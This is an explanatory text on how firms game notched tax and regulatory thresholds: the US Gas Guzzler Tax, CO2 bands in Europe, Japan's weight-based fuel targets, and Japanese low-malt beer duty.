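Ratings go to one decimal place, and the Gas Guzzler Tax is $5,400 on a car rated 14.4 mpg but $4,500 on one rated 14.5. Raising a model's rating by that tenth saves the manufacturer $900 on each car of that model it sells, while raising it further, from 14.5 to 15.4, saves no more tax.

The rating comes from a laboratory test. The carmaker runs the car on a dynamometer, a treadmill for cars, over set city and highway courses, and calculates fuel use from the exhaust gases. The tax rating is a weighted average of the two results, with 55% on city driving.

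The Gas Guzzler Tax applies to few cars. In 2008 it applied to 77 of the 1,248 combinations of engine and transmission on the US market, and most of those 77 were expensive performance cars. The tax raised about $172 million that year.

### The digit after the decimal point

Sallee and Slemrod avoided much of the usual argument about the counterfactual distribution by looking only at the last digit of each rating. Without the tax, a carmaker would have no reason to prefer 17.5 mpg to 17.4, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. Since every threshold falls at .5, they could also pool the cars from all the bands.

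Between 1991 and 2009, 150 taxed models had ratings ending in .5 and 99 had ratings ending in .4. If the two endings were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. With the neighbouring digits included, 295 models were just above a threshold and 200 just below.

Sallee and Slemrod tested whether there are more cars at .5 than at .4 simply because carmakers offer more models at higher fuel economy. If the number of models did not vary with fuel economy, they would expect 124.5 of the 249 models to end in .5. Curves fitted to the rest of the distribution raised that figure to 125.4 at most. Cars too efficient to owe the tax did not cluster at .5, and neither did exempt light trucks with the same fuel economy as taxed cars, so a quirk of the test is an unlikely explanation.

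Popular models were more likely to be on the cheaper side of a threshold. Sallee and Slemrod's estimate implies that doubling a model's sales raises that likelihood by about 3 percentage points. This makes sense if developing an adjustment costs about the same however many cars the company sells. The main exceptions to the clustering were luxury cars with very low fuel-economy ratings, which sell in small numbers to people who may not care about a few hundred dollars.

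In the varnish model, a larger levy widens the bunching window. Yet among the taxed cars, bunching was no stronger at thresholds where more money was at stake. The largest jumps in tax apply to the least efficient cars, and their buyers' indifference to the tax may have hidden the effect.

The tax records do not include cars that just escaped the tax, so Sallee and Slemrod used Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test results from 1998 to 2007 for those cars. Using the same curve-fitting method that Kleven and Waseem used in Pakistan, they predicted that 57% of the cars within 1 mpg of the 22.5 mpg threshold would be above it. The actual share was 82%. These figures imply that about 58% of the cars that would otherwise have fallen just short were moved above the threshold, although the paper puts the share at more than two-thirds.

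A car that reaches 22.5 mpg saves $1,000 in tax, more than at most other thresholds. It also avoids being officially labeled a gas guzzler, and Sallee and Slemrod suggest that carmakers would pay something for that alone.

### Belly pans and skipped gears

Carmakers can raise a rating by a tenth or two in the last few months before production. They can substitute lighter parts, use a low-friction lubricant, fit different tires or reprogram the car to change gear at different speeds. They can also add a spoiler or a belly pan, a panel under the car that smooths the flow of air.

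A redesign changes the engine, the transmission, the body shape or the overall weight. Engineers settle these several years ahead, before anyone has tested the car. A company that aims for about 17 mpg at that stage cannot know whether the car will get 17.4 or 17.6, which fall on either side of a threshold. The clusters at .5 and .6 therefore mostly reflect late adjustments.

Carmakers don't like to discuss this, so Sallee and Slemrod relied partly on conversations with EPA officials and people who had worked in the industry. Repeating the test until they got a good result would be cheaper still, but the rules require companies to report every valid test and average the results. Reducing a car's weight slightly may be another shortcut. In an earlier draft, Sallee and Slemrod noted that the dynamometer's resistance depends on the car's weight class, so a slightly lighter car can get a noticeably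 better rating if it falls into a lower weight class.

Sallee (2010), in *The Taxation of Fuel Economy*, counts all these late adjustments as gaming because they save a lot of tax and very little gasoline. But a belly pan slightly reduces fuel use on the road. A better example of gaming is the "skip shift", which forces drivers of some manual cars to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many drivers believe that carmakers install it to reduce the tax, and they can buy kits advertised to disable it. A car with one of these kits keeps its good rating but may use as much fuel as one built without the feature.

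### Rounding on the window label

Carmakers also face notches that involve no tax. Every new car sold in the United States carries a label with its city and highway fuel economy in whole numbers. A highway figure of 29.49 appears on the label as 29, and 29.50 appears as 30. Sallee and Slemrod call this a presentation notch.

The label and the tax use the same tests but convert the results differently. Drivers had complained that they got fewer miles per gallon than the labels showed, so from 1986 the EPA multiplied the city result by 0.9 and the highway result by 0.78 before rounding. The tax kept the old, higher figures. Under those rules, a car that achieved 20 mpg on the city test and 27 on the highway test had a tax rating of about 22.6, just high enough to avoid the tax, but its label showed 18 and 21. A car can therefore be close to a tax threshold without being close to a label threshold.

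Of the 1,424 models within 0.1 of a rounding point for the highway label, 791 (56%) were on the better side. For the city label, 742 of 1,382 (54%) were. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors bunched more, with 64% of their models near a city-label rounding point on the better side. They sell a larger share of their cars in the United States than foreign companies do, and they had long experience of adjusting cars to meet the federal fleet standards, which set a minimum average fuel economy for each company.

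Sallee and Slemrod used the labels to estimate how much buyers value fuel economy. If a tax threshold worth $800 and a rounding point on the label cause the same amount of bunching, and the adjustments cost the same, then the higher number on the label should also be worth $800. By this method, one more mile per gallon on the label was worth between $402 and $752. A typical improvement in the city figure saved fuel worth about $385, and one in the highway figure saved about $165.

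These estimates are weak because they depend on how much bunching increases with the money at stake. The evidence for that relationship comes almost entirely from the 22.5 mpg threshold, where carmakers may have been avoiding the gas guzzler name as much as the $1,000 tax. The label results are better evidence that companies will adjust a product to reach a rounder number if they think buyers look at that number.

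### Canada's surprise announcement

In March 2007 the Canadian government introduced a feebate, a combination of fees on inefficient vehicles and rebates on efficient ones. Canada measures fuel economy in litres per 100 kilometres, so a lower figure is better. The fee, called the Green Levy, was $1,000 at 13 litres and rose by $1,000 at each further litre, up to $4,000 at 16 litres or more. It exempted pickup trucks but covered sport-utility vehicles (SUVs) and vans.

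The rebate program, EcoAuto, paid $2,000 for a car that used 5.5 litres per 100 km or less, $1,500 for one that used up to 6.0 and $1,000 for one that used up to 6.5. Light trucks had higher limits, from 7.3 to 8.3 litres. Cars that could also run on a fuel made mostly of ethanol got $1,000 if they used 13 litres or less.

The announcement seems to have surprised the industry, which makes the scheme a useful experiment. Carmakers had already designed and tested their 2007 models, but they had a few months to adjust the 2008 versions. Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years. Most stayed in the same band, 41 moved to a better one and 5 to a worse one.

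A general improvement in fuel economy could produce the same pattern, so they looked more closely at the 71 models that had been within 0.3 litres of a better band in 2007. At around 13 litres, that is about 0.4 mpg. Of the 56 models whose fuel use changed, 34 crossed the threshold, 26 of them by a tenth of a litre or less, and only 3 improved but fell just short. The other 19 used more fuel than before, so the scheme didn't determine every change.

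Across the whole sample, 28% of the models within 0.3 litres of a better band improved by at least that much, compared with 13.5% of the others. This evidence improves on the US decimals by following the same models before and after the policy, but it covers only one year and a few dozen cars. In their earlier draft, Sallee and Slemrod found more adjustment in Canada than their US estimates predicted. They suspected that the prediction was wrong, partly because it ignored differences in sales.

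The government intended the fees and rebates to roughly cancel out. According to Sallee, the government collected $64 million in fees and paid $95 million in rebates in 2008, when the fees applied to 2% of vehicle sales and the rebates to 6.4%. EcoAuto was temporary and ended on 31 December 2008. The Green Levy had no planned end date and was still in force in late 2010.

### Why the notches waste money

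A tax on inefficient cars is supposed to make carmakers improve them, so bunching is not a failure in itself. Sallee and Slemrod object to the notches because they reward the wrong improvements.

They assume that society gains $800 whenever a car improves by 1 mpg, which they take as the average rate of the tax. A smooth tax would then reward a carmaker with $80 for each 0.1 mpg improvement. Carmakers would make every improvement that cost less than $80 per 0.1 mpg and skip the rest, which is the best outcome for society.

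Suppose instead that the tax falls by $800 at 17.5 mpg, 18.5 mpg and so on. The maker of a car at 17.4 mpg saves $800 by adding 0.1 mpg, so it will spend up to $800 on an improvement worth $80. The maker of a car at 17.6 mpg would save nothing from the same improvement and will not spend even $10 on it. The notched tax therefore encourages expensive improvements to cars just below a threshold, while cheap improvements to other cars go undone.

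Sallee and Slemrod summarize the effect of the late adjustments in one formula:

net gain = (e − τ/2) × ΔX.

Here e is the value to society of one extra mile per gallon (mpg) on one car, ΔX is the total mpg gained across all cars, and τ is the average tax saving per mpg among the improvements companies made. Dividing τ by two reflects the assumption that the costs of these improvements are spread evenly between zero and the tax saved, so the average improvement costs half what it saves in tax. If τ is more than twice e, the adjustments as a whole make society worse off.

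The decimals of 1,476 taxed models from 1980 to 2009 suggest that about 4 cars in every 100 moved over a threshold, gaining 0.17 mpg each on average. For every 100 taxed cars, the calculation is as follows:

- The carmakers saved about $3,160 in tax.
- They spent half of that, $1,580, on the adjustments.
- The cars gained 0.66 mpg in total, worth $530 to society at $800 each.
- The net loss was therefore $1,050, or $10.50 per taxed car.

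In the formula, τ is $4,766, nearly six times e. Sallee and Slemrod estimate that a smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70 per car from the same kinds of adjustment. Each mile per gallon cost carmakers an average of $2,383 under the notches, but would have cost $400 under the smooth tax because no company would have paid more than $800.

The result depends on the $800, which comes from the tax schedule, not from an estimate of the harm gasoline does. The adjustments would break even if 1 mpg were worth $2,383 to society. For a car that gets 20 mpg and lasts 120,000 miles, the harm would have to exceed $8 per gallon saved. For a car that gets 13 mpg, the same improvement saves more fuel, so the harm would have to be about $3.60 per gallon. Both figures are high compared with the $2.50 a gallon that Sallee and Slemrod assume drivers paid for gasoline, so their conclusion looks fairly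 safe.

The total loss was small, however. The tax is at least $1,000 per taxed car, so the $172 million raised in 2008 came from at most 172,000 cars. A loss of $10.50 on each would total less than $2 million. This estimate covers only late adjustments and leaves out any benefit from people buying more efficient cars.

Sallee and Slemrod mention one defense of notches in principle, from the economists Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen. Blinder and Rosen's 1985 simulations showed that a subsidy with a single notch can be better value than one that pays for every unit, because less money goes to things people would have done anyway. The government would have to place the notch carefully, though, and Sallee and Slemrod suspect that most notches are just rough approximations of a smooth schedule.

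Even if the steps were smoothed, miles per gallon would be an awkward unit for a tax, because the same one-mpg gain saves less fuel at a higher rating. Over 120,000 miles, going from 20.5 to 21.5 mpg saves about 272 gallons and $300 in tax, or $1.10 per gallon saved. Going from 21.5 to 22.5 mpg saves about 248 gallons and $1,000 in tax, or $4.03 per gallon saved. It is easier to base a fair tax on Canada's unit, litres per 100 kilometres, because each litre off the rating saves the same amount of fuel over a given distance. Sallee would rather tax gasoline directly, which would also affect cars already on the road.

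### Light trucks and cars nobody built

The decimals in fuel economy ratings reveal only late changes to vehicles that companies decided to build and sell as cars. They don't show whether a company dropped an inefficient model, designed a model from the start to get 24 mpg, or chose to sell families an SUV instead of a large sedan.

The shift to light trucks may have mattered far more than belly pans. The Gas Guzzler Tax exempts light trucks, which include pickups, minivans and SUVs. Sallee reports that light trucks grew from 10% of the market in 1978 to about half by 2010. Cars that got between 20 and 22.5 mpg almost disappeared once the tax applied to them, and light trucks with the same fuel economy took nearly all of their market share. Some new models, such as the Chrysler PT Cruiser, looked much like cars but qualified as trucks.

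The tax was only one cause of this shift. The fleet standards also treated trucks more leniently, and many buyers wanted SUVs. In 2006 the tax applied to 0.7% of the vehicles sold in the United States, so it could not have had much direct effect on the country's fuel use. Even a fall in sales of taxed cars might not have saved fuel, because a company that was only just meeting its fleet standard could respond by selling fewer of its most efficient models.

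The tax is still in force, and in August 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Gas Guzzler Tax* rule listed the same amounts as in 1991. Inflation has reduced their real value by more than half. According to EPA's *Gas Guzzler Tax* page, Congress left out trucks, minivans and SUVs because few were available in 1978 and people rarely used them except for business. *The Mercedes-Maybach S680 And GLS Both Get 15 MPG* (Nelson, 2026) describes a luxury sedan that owes the tax and a luxury SUV from the same company that does not, although both have the same fuel economy.

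The exemption has lasted partly because the tax statute defines a truck by the rules in force on 9 November 1978. In September 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, changed how it classifies vehicles for the fleet standards (*The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III*, 2026), but the tax will keep using the 1978 definition unless Congress changes the law.

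## Emission and weight bands for cars in Europe and Japan

European car taxes based on carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions affect far more of the car market than the US Gas Guzzler Tax does. Léon-Gómez, Teixidó and Verde (2024), in *Vehicle taxes as a climate policy instrument*, report that 23 European countries tax the purchase or ownership of cars at least partly by their CO2 emissions. The tax depends on the car's official emissions in grams per kilometre (g/km), measured in a laboratory test.

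Some of these schedules rise more abruptly than others. In Britain, the first-year charge for vehicle excise duty, the annual tax on keeping a car on the road, depends on which of about a dozen CO2 bands the car falls in. Britons who use a company car privately pay income tax on a percentage of its list price, and the percentage rises in steps of about 5 g/km. The Dutch purchase tax charges a rate per gram that rises from one bracket to the next, so most of its thresholds are kinks, but Dutch company-car drivers faced notches. *The Effects of CO2 emission based taxes*, a thesis from Leiden University, found that almost all the Dutch thresholds visibly affected the distribution of new cars in 2013 and 2014.

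### The French bonus-malus

In October 2007 the French government announced a feebate called the bonus-malus. The rebate, or bonus, applied to cars ordered from December, and the fee, or malus, to cars first registered from January 2008. D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin (2011) give the schedule in *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation*.

| Official CO2 (g/km) | Rebate or fee | Loss from one gram above the band | Share of 2007 sales |
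|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or less | €5,000 rebate | €4,000 | none |
| 61 to 100 | €1,000 rebate | €300 | 0.0% |
| 101 to 120 | €700 rebate | €500 | 18.4% |
| 121 to 130 | €200 rebate | €200 | 10.2% |
| 131 to 160 | none | €200 | 45.4% |
| 161 to 165 | €200 fee | €550 | 3.2% |
| 166 to 200 | €750 fee | €850 | 15.9% |
| 201 to 250 | €1,600 fee | €1,000 | 5.0% |
| 251 or more | €2,600 fee | none | 1.9% |

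A car emitting 120 g/km of CO2 qualified for €500 more than one emitting 121 g/km. Over 150,000 km, that one-gram difference adds up to 150 kg of CO2, so the French government was paying about €3,300 per tonne avoided. The carbon tax that parliament passed in 2009, and the Constitutional Court rejected, would have charged €17 a tonne.

The share of new cars emitting 101 to 120 g/km rose from about 20% at the end of 2007 to nearly 50% at the start of 2009, while the share emitting 166 to 200 g/km fell from nearly 15% to 5%. Yet the average emissions of new cars fell only 5% below their earlier trend. Many buyers had probably chosen a car at 120 g/km over one at 121 or 122, and sales clustered near the top of the cheaper bands.

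The €700 rebate was less than 5% of the price of a typical car in its band, which seems too little to explain such a large shift. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues suggest that buyers may also care about the band itself. The bands largely matched the letters on the EU energy label, which had been compulsory since May 2006, and sales were already bunching below the band limits in 2007. A tax on company cars had used the same bands since 2006, so carmakers may have been aiming for them too.

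### Buyers' switching and carmakers' redesign

Sales can bunch below a threshold because carmakers redesign their models or because buyers choose different ones. Researchers can separate the two causes by comparing sales with the list of models on offer. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues calculated the average emissions of the cars on sale in France each month, counting each model once regardless of its sales. That average showed no break in 2008. Carmakers had only two months' notice, and a modified car needs a new certificate, which typically takes several months. The early response therefore came almost entirely from buyers switching models.

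Carmakers later learned to design cars that tested just below the thresholds, according to *Practical lessons in vehicle efficiency policy*, an article from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization. The article doesn't give the number of cars redesigned, so it is unclear how much of the response in those later years was redesign and how much was switching. The government lost about €300 million a year on the scheme in its first three years, partly because it had not expected this response. It lowered the thresholds, cut the rebates and made the steps smaller. In 2017 it replaced the steps in the fee with a continuous line from 126 to 190 g/km, so each additional gram in that range raised the fee.

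D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues estimate that the scheme raised total emissions in 2008 despite the switching, mainly because it made so many cars cheaper. Sales in the spring of 2008 were about 13% higher than in the previous autumn, although fuel prices were rising. Manufacturing a car releases about 5.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of car, so making a 1.1-tonne hatchback emits as much as driving it about 50,000 km at 120 g/km. People also drive more when each kilometre costs less.

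This conclusion depends on how much of the sales increase the scheme caused. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues left out the three months around its launch, when buyers were rushing to avoid the fee or waiting for the rebate, but a few months of sales are a weak basis for a long-term forecast. The problem was also partly due to the scheme's generosity. With the same notches but smaller rebates, or fees that started at a lower emissions level, it would have added fewer cars to the road.

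### Spain's fixed threshold

Spain left the emission threshold in its car registration tax unchanged. From 2008, buyers paid no tax on a car rated at 120 g/km or less. The tax was 4.75% of the price from 121 to 160 g/km, 9.75% from 161 to 200 and 14.75% above 200. For the average car in 2010, a rating of 121 rather than 120 g/km added about €790 in tax.

Léon-Gómez and colleagues studied all new cars sold to private buyers between 2010 and 2020, using the curve-fitting method that Kleven and Waseem applied to Pakistani incomes. They estimate that the 120 g/km threshold led to about 388,000 extra sales of cars at or just below it and cost the government about €335 million in tax. Any clusters at 160 and 200 g/km were too small to distinguish from chance.

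The estimated size of the main cluster depends on where it begins. The researchers found 391,000 extra cars when they pooled all the years and included cars at 119 g/km, but 112,000 when they counted only cars at exactly 120. They attribute the cluster to carmakers' strategy, which could mean redesign or discounts on cars that already qualified. Since they observe sales, some of the cluster may also come from buyers switching cars, as in France.

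They put the CO2 saved at only 27,000 tonnes over the cars' lifetimes, or about €12,300 of lost tax per tonne. But their figures imply about 11,200 km per car, roughly one year's driving. Over 15 years, the saving would be about 400,000 tonnes and the lost tax about €820 per tonne. That is still a very high price, but it overstates the cost to society because part of the lost tax is a transfer to buyers and carmakers.

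The bunching faded as cars improved. The extra cars at the threshold fell from 13.6% of sales in 2010 to 1.6% by 2020. By then an ordinary new car could meet the 2008 threshold without special effort, so the tax gave its maker no reason to improve it.

A national tax may also do less for the climate than it seems to. EU law limits the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars across the union. When that limit is binding, a company that sells more low-emission cars in one country can sell more high-emission cars in another. Léon-Gómez and colleagues suspect this partly explains why new cars in France and the Netherlands, which revised their taxes regularly, became cleaner on average than those in Spain.

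### How the test came apart from the road

These taxes and the EU limits all use the official figure, which became a steadily worse guide to what cars emit on the road. Until 2017 carmakers used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test designed in the 1980s. It simulated an 11 km trip at an average of about 34 km/h, with gentle acceleration and the air conditioning off. Carmakers could test a car without its heavy optional extras and start with a fully charged battery, so the engine didn't have to charge it. They could then declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one.

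Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, compared official figures with the fuel use that drivers recorded on Spritmonitor.de, a German website. Cars first registered in 2001 emitted 4% more on the road than in the test. The gap rose to a peak of about 37% for cars registered in 2016.

Between 2009, when the EU adopted its limits, and 2020, the official emissions of new cars fell by 26%, but their road emissions fell by only 12% because the gap between laboratory and road results grew. A constant percentage gap would have mattered less, since a 10% cut in the laboratory would still have meant a 10% cut on the road.

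The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) began to replace the old test in 2017. It is longer and faster, and it accounts for optional equipment. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. Both figures are for cars registered in the same year, so the difference reflects the test alone.

The new test gave most cars a higher official figure, so governments that taxed by CO2 had to adjust their thresholds or accept a tax increase. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports that Spain's tax now starts at 145 g/km. Spain seems to have converted its 2008 threshold of 120 g/km to the new test rather than relaxed it, since *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (ICCT, 2024) uses a conversion factor of 1.21, and 120 × 1.21 is about 145.

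The gap has started to grow again, but slowly. It was about 12% for cars registered in 2023, according to drivers' records. Since 2021 new cars have had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance. Díaz and colleagues analyzed readings from about 8 million cars, leaving out plug-in hybrids, and found a gap of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. The gap is probably larger in these readings because they include company cars, and earlier research found that the gap for company cars was about 8 percentage points wider than for private cars. EU law requires the European Commission to assess whether it can use the readings to adjust each carmaker's emissions from 2030. This adjustment would remove much of the reward for gaming the test.

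### Who gains when firms game the test

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) examines whether carmakers' gaming of the EU test hurt car buyers. The Cato Institute's summary of the paper puts the average gap between laboratory and on-road fuel consumption above 50% for 2014 models. This is higher than the German drivers' records suggest, perhaps because Reynaert and Sallee's data come from Dutch fuel cards, which mostly belong to company-car drivers. They estimate that about 65% of the fuel-economy gains measured in the laboratory since the policy began were false. At $40 per tonne of CO2, the missing reductions were worth $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014.

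Gaming misleads buyers about fuel costs, so they may pay too much or choose the wrong car. But it also costs carmakers less than engineering real improvements, and they pass some of that saving on in lower prices.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that meeting an emission limit honestly adds €1,000 to the cost of a car, saves its owner €600 in fuel and prevents €700 of climate damage. Society gains €300, but the buyer loses €400 if the carmaker passes on the whole cost. If the carmaker instead games the test for €100 and passes that on, the buyer saves no fuel but loses only €100. Even if the false rating lets the carmaker charge another €200, the buyer is still €100 better off than under honest compliance, while everyone else bears the €700 of climate damage.

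Reynaert and Sallee simulated the European car market under a wide range of assumptions and found that buyers gained from gaming on balance, even when it fooled them, because lower prices substantially outweighed the harm from false information. This result depends on carmakers passing on their savings, and buyers would be better off still with the same low prices and accurate labels. A government can't count on customers to expose gaming, because both they and the carmakers benefit from it. A CO2-based tax adds to the buyers' gain, since they pay less tax when the reported emissions are falsely low.

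### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs down. Its official CO2 figure depends heavily on an assumption about how often people drive on electricity. Ignoring the small amount of fuel used while the battery is charged, the calculation is

official CO2 = (1 − u) × c,

where c is what the car emits once the battery is flat and u, the utility factor, is the assumed share of electric driving. If c is 150 g/km and u is 80%, the official figure is 30 g/km. If owners in fact drive on electricity only 20% of the time, the car emits 120 g/km, four times its rating.

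The readings from real cars are worse than this example. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official figure, and those from 2023 emitted 401% more, or five times the official figure, mainly because people drove on electricity much less than the test assumed. For cars registered in 2024, The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports an average of 145 g/km on the road, against an official 24 g/km. These figures come from an analysis of 220,000 cars by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, but the underlying readings are the EU's.

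On France's 2008 schedule, a car rated at 24 g/km would have earned a €5,000 rebate and one rated at 145 g/km would have earned nothing. Some actual tax breaks were nearly as generous. In 2013 Dutch drivers paid no income tax on the private use of a new company car rated at 50 g/km or less, and several plug-in hybrids qualified. The tax break depended on which car was bought, so drivers kept it even if they never plugged the car in.

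The gap also makes it easier for carmakers to meet the EU limits. Between 2018 and 2023, the official emissions of new cars, excluding fully electric ones, fell by 16%, while their road emissions fell by 1%. Plug-in hybrids probably account for much of the difference. From 2021 to 2023, the gap averaged 18% without plug-in hybrids and 47% with them across the makes that Díaz and colleagues studied. It was 163% at Volvo, which sells many plug-in hybrids.

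The European Commission has begun to correct the utility factor. According to Transport & Environment, the first change took effect in 2025, and a second is due in 2027 and 2028. Carmakers want the second cancelled. The German research institute Öko-Institut, which studied the changes with two other institutes, expects them to narrow the gap significantly but not close it. It estimates that suspending the changes could add up to 25 million tonnes of CO2 in Germany alone.

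### Japan's weight steps

In Europe, gaming mostly meant that the harm fell less than the official figure, but Japan's fuel-economy rules gave carmakers a reason to increase the harm by making cars heavier. The target, set in kilometres per litre, became easier in steps as a car's weight rose. Under the standard in force until 2010, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kg. Each company had to meet the average target for the cars it sold, so adding a few kilograms to one model could make up for poor fuel economy elsewhere in its range.

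Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They grouped the models by weight into 10 kg bins. The bins that began at a threshold held far more models than expected, with 3.75 times the expected number at 1,520 kg and 8.5 times at 2,020 kg.

When the government introduced a new standard with different weight steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new thresholds. This is strong evidence that the rules caused the clusters, because neither buyers' tastes nor engineering would explain the move. Ito and Sallee counted models rather than sales, so the clusters reflect what carmakers built, not buyers switching between models.

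Ito and Sallee estimated the counterfactual distribution by the same kind of curve-fitting. They assumed that each extra model had started on the weight step just below the threshold, and raised the curve there until the totals matched. They then calculated how much weight these models had gained. Some cars may have gained enough to cross two steps, which would make the true increase larger than their estimate.

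Carmakers made an estimated 10% of models heavier to reach a threshold, adding an average of 110 kg, or about a tenth of the car's weight. The estimated increase was smaller under the new standard, typically between 50 and 70 kg, partly because the new steps were about half as wide and the estimation method allows a car to move up only one step.

Extra weight makes a car burn more fuel, which is the opposite of what the rules were for. It also makes the car more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other vehicles. Ito and Sallee estimated the cost of that danger alone. Earlier research had found that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the chance that a car is involved in a death during its lifetime by 0.09 percentage points. For 110 kg, or 242 pounds, and a value of $9.3 million per life, the cost is

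0.242 × 0.0009 × $9.3 million ≈ $2,026 per affected car.

Japan bought about 5 million new cars a year. If 10% of them were affected, the annual cost was about $1 billion. The same figures imply about 109 extra deaths over the lifetimes of each year's cars, although the paper gives 103. Japan had roughly 6,000 road deaths a year at the time.

This is a rough estimate. It assumes that the heavier models sold as well as the others, since the 10% is a share of models, not of sales, and it relies on one estimate of how weight affects deaths. But it leaves out the extra fuel, so the total harm from the added weight may well be larger.

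From 2009 the Japanese government also paid buyers about $1,000 for any car that met the new fuel-economy target for its weight, or $700 for very small cars, called kei cars. Suppose a car weighed 1,500 kg and travelled 13.5 km per litre, short of its target of 14.4. The maker could improve the engine, or it could add 40 kg to lower the target to 13.2. If the extra weight didn't reduce the car's fuel economy below 13.2, the buyer would receive the subsidy for a heavier and less efficient car.

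One reason for such allowances is that a single target for all cars would require very expensive changes to large models and almost none to small ones. Ito and Sallee's simulations suggest that the weight-based rules were more efficient than a single target that every car had to meet separately, but less efficient than a single target with trading. Under trading, companies that can improve their cars cheaply can exceed the target and sell the surplus to companies that can't, and no company gains by adding weight. The allowances may also have political reasons. Europe's limits are looser for carmakers whose cars are heavier, reportedly to help German manufacturers.

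Replacing the steps with a smooth slope would largely solve this problem for the Gas Guzzler Tax, but not for weight-based targets, because the distortion comes from rewarding weight at all. If the target eased a little with every added kilogram, every carmaker would have a small reason to add weight, and the added weight would produce no cluster for researchers to find. A levy on training compute, which is only a proxy for a model's capability, would have the same problem if it allowed developers more compute based on some other feature that they could easily change.

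## Low-malt beer in Japan and heavier cigars in the United States

Just as Japanese carmakers made cars heavier to get an easier fuel-economy target, Japanese brewers changed their recipes to pay less beer duty. They cut the malt, and later replaced it with peas and soybeans, until the drink no longer counted as beer. American cigar makers made small cigars slightly heavier so that they would count as large ones. The brewers and cigar makers both moved a product into a lower-taxed category, and customers kept using it for the same purpose.

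### Beer below the malt line

Japan charged duty on beer by volume, at a rate that depended on its malt content. Malt is sprouted grain, usually barley, that gives beer much of its flavour. Under the early rules, described in The Japan Times' *No sacrifice made in taste of new low malt beers* (1999), a drink counted as beer if malt made up at least 67% of its fermentable ingredients. The duty on a 350ml can of beer was 77.7 yen, about a third of the 225 yen shop price. A drink with less malt was classed as happoshu, which means "sparkling alcoholic drink". The duty on a can of happoshu was 53.4 yen if it had 25% to 66% malt and 29.2 yen if it had less than 25%.

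In 1994, during a recession, Suntory launched a happoshu called Hop's Nama with 65% malt. It tasted much like ordinary beer, and cutting the malt from 67% to 65% saved 24 yen in tax per can, about a tenth of the price. Brewers could also replace malt with cheaper ingredients such as rice and cornstarch.

In 1996 the government extended the full beer duty to drinks with 50% malt or more, so a recipe like that of Hop's Nama no longer saved any tax. The duty on drinks with less than 25% malt rose to 36.75 yen, but that was still 41 yen below the duty on beer, a bigger saving than Hop's Nama had ever offered.

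Happoshu's share of the combined beer and happoshu market kept rising, from 2.7% in 1995 to 13.6% in 1998, 31.4% in 2001 and 38.9% in the first part of 2002, according to shipment figures from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute. The combined market hardly grew between 1995 and 2001, while beer shipments fell by 27%, so happoshu mostly replaced beer. If all the happoshu sold in 2001 had less than 25% malt, and people would otherwise have bought the same amount of beer, the government lost about 260 billion yen in duty that year. The true loss was probably lower, since some people would have drunk less at beer prices.

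### Third beer

In May 2003 Japan's government again raised the duty on happoshu with less than 25% malt, from 36.75 to 46.99 yen a can, according to the National Tax Agency. Shops raised the price by about 10 yen, Just Drinks reported in *Japan tax increase passed onto happoshu drinkers*, so drinkers paid nearly all of the increase. The reform also widened the definition of happoshu to include fizzy drinks made from unmalted barley or wheat, so brewers could no longer avoid the duty by replacing malt with those grains.

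Brewers turned to other ingredients. The National Tax Agency's *酒税率一覧表*, a table of the liquor tax rates in force from May 2006, already defines what drinkers call "third beer". The brewer ferments sugar, hops and water with protein from soybeans, peas or corn. The agency's table for 2023 to 2026 also covers happoshu mixed with a spirit distilled from barley or wheat, so some third beers did contain malt. The definition is detailed enough to include tripotassium citrate in one permitted recipe, so officials probably wrote it around drinks already on sale.

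The tax on third beer was 28 yen a can, 49 yen less than the tax on beer. The lowest-malt happoshu had initially been taxed 48.5 yen less than beer. After two tax rises aimed at happoshu, brewers therefore had a product with a slightly larger tax advantage than the one they started with.

Misclassifying a drink could be very expensive. Nishiyama (2019), in *「第三のビール」をめぐる課税訴訟*, describes a brewer that launched a third beer in June 2013 and advertised it as free of carbohydrates and purines. In January 2014 the tax authority asked how the company made it. The company decided that the drink was ordinary beer and paid about 11.5 billion yen in extra duty, equal to the 49-yen difference in duty on about 235 million cans. It later argued that the drink had been third beer after all and asked for a refund. The tax authority refused, and the dispute went to court. The court let the company keep its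 process secret, so the published judgment doesn't show how it made the drink.

### Japan's single rate

Under a 2017 tax reform, Japan instead planned to bring the three rates together in steps. The Ministry of Finance explained that tax gaps between similar drinks were affecting which products companies developed and how much they sold. It planned to cut the duty on beer and raise it on the others, keeping total revenue about the same.

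| From | Beer (yen per 350ml can) | Happoshu under 25% malt | Third beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 77.7 | 29.2 | – |
| 1996 | 77.7 | 36.75 | – |
| May 2003 | 77.7 | 46.99 | – |
| May 2006 | 77 | 46.99 | 28 |
| October 2020 | 70 | 46.99 | 37.8 |
| October 2023 | 63.35 | 46.99 | 46.99 |
| October 2026 | 54.25 | 54.25 | 54.25 |

Once third beer and happoshu were taxed at the same rate, the government no longer needed separate names for them. From October 2023, it required third beers to be labeled as happoshu, as Suntory's *「酒類の品目等の表示義務」改正に伴う新ジャンル商品の品目及び税率適用区分の表示変更について* (2024) explains.

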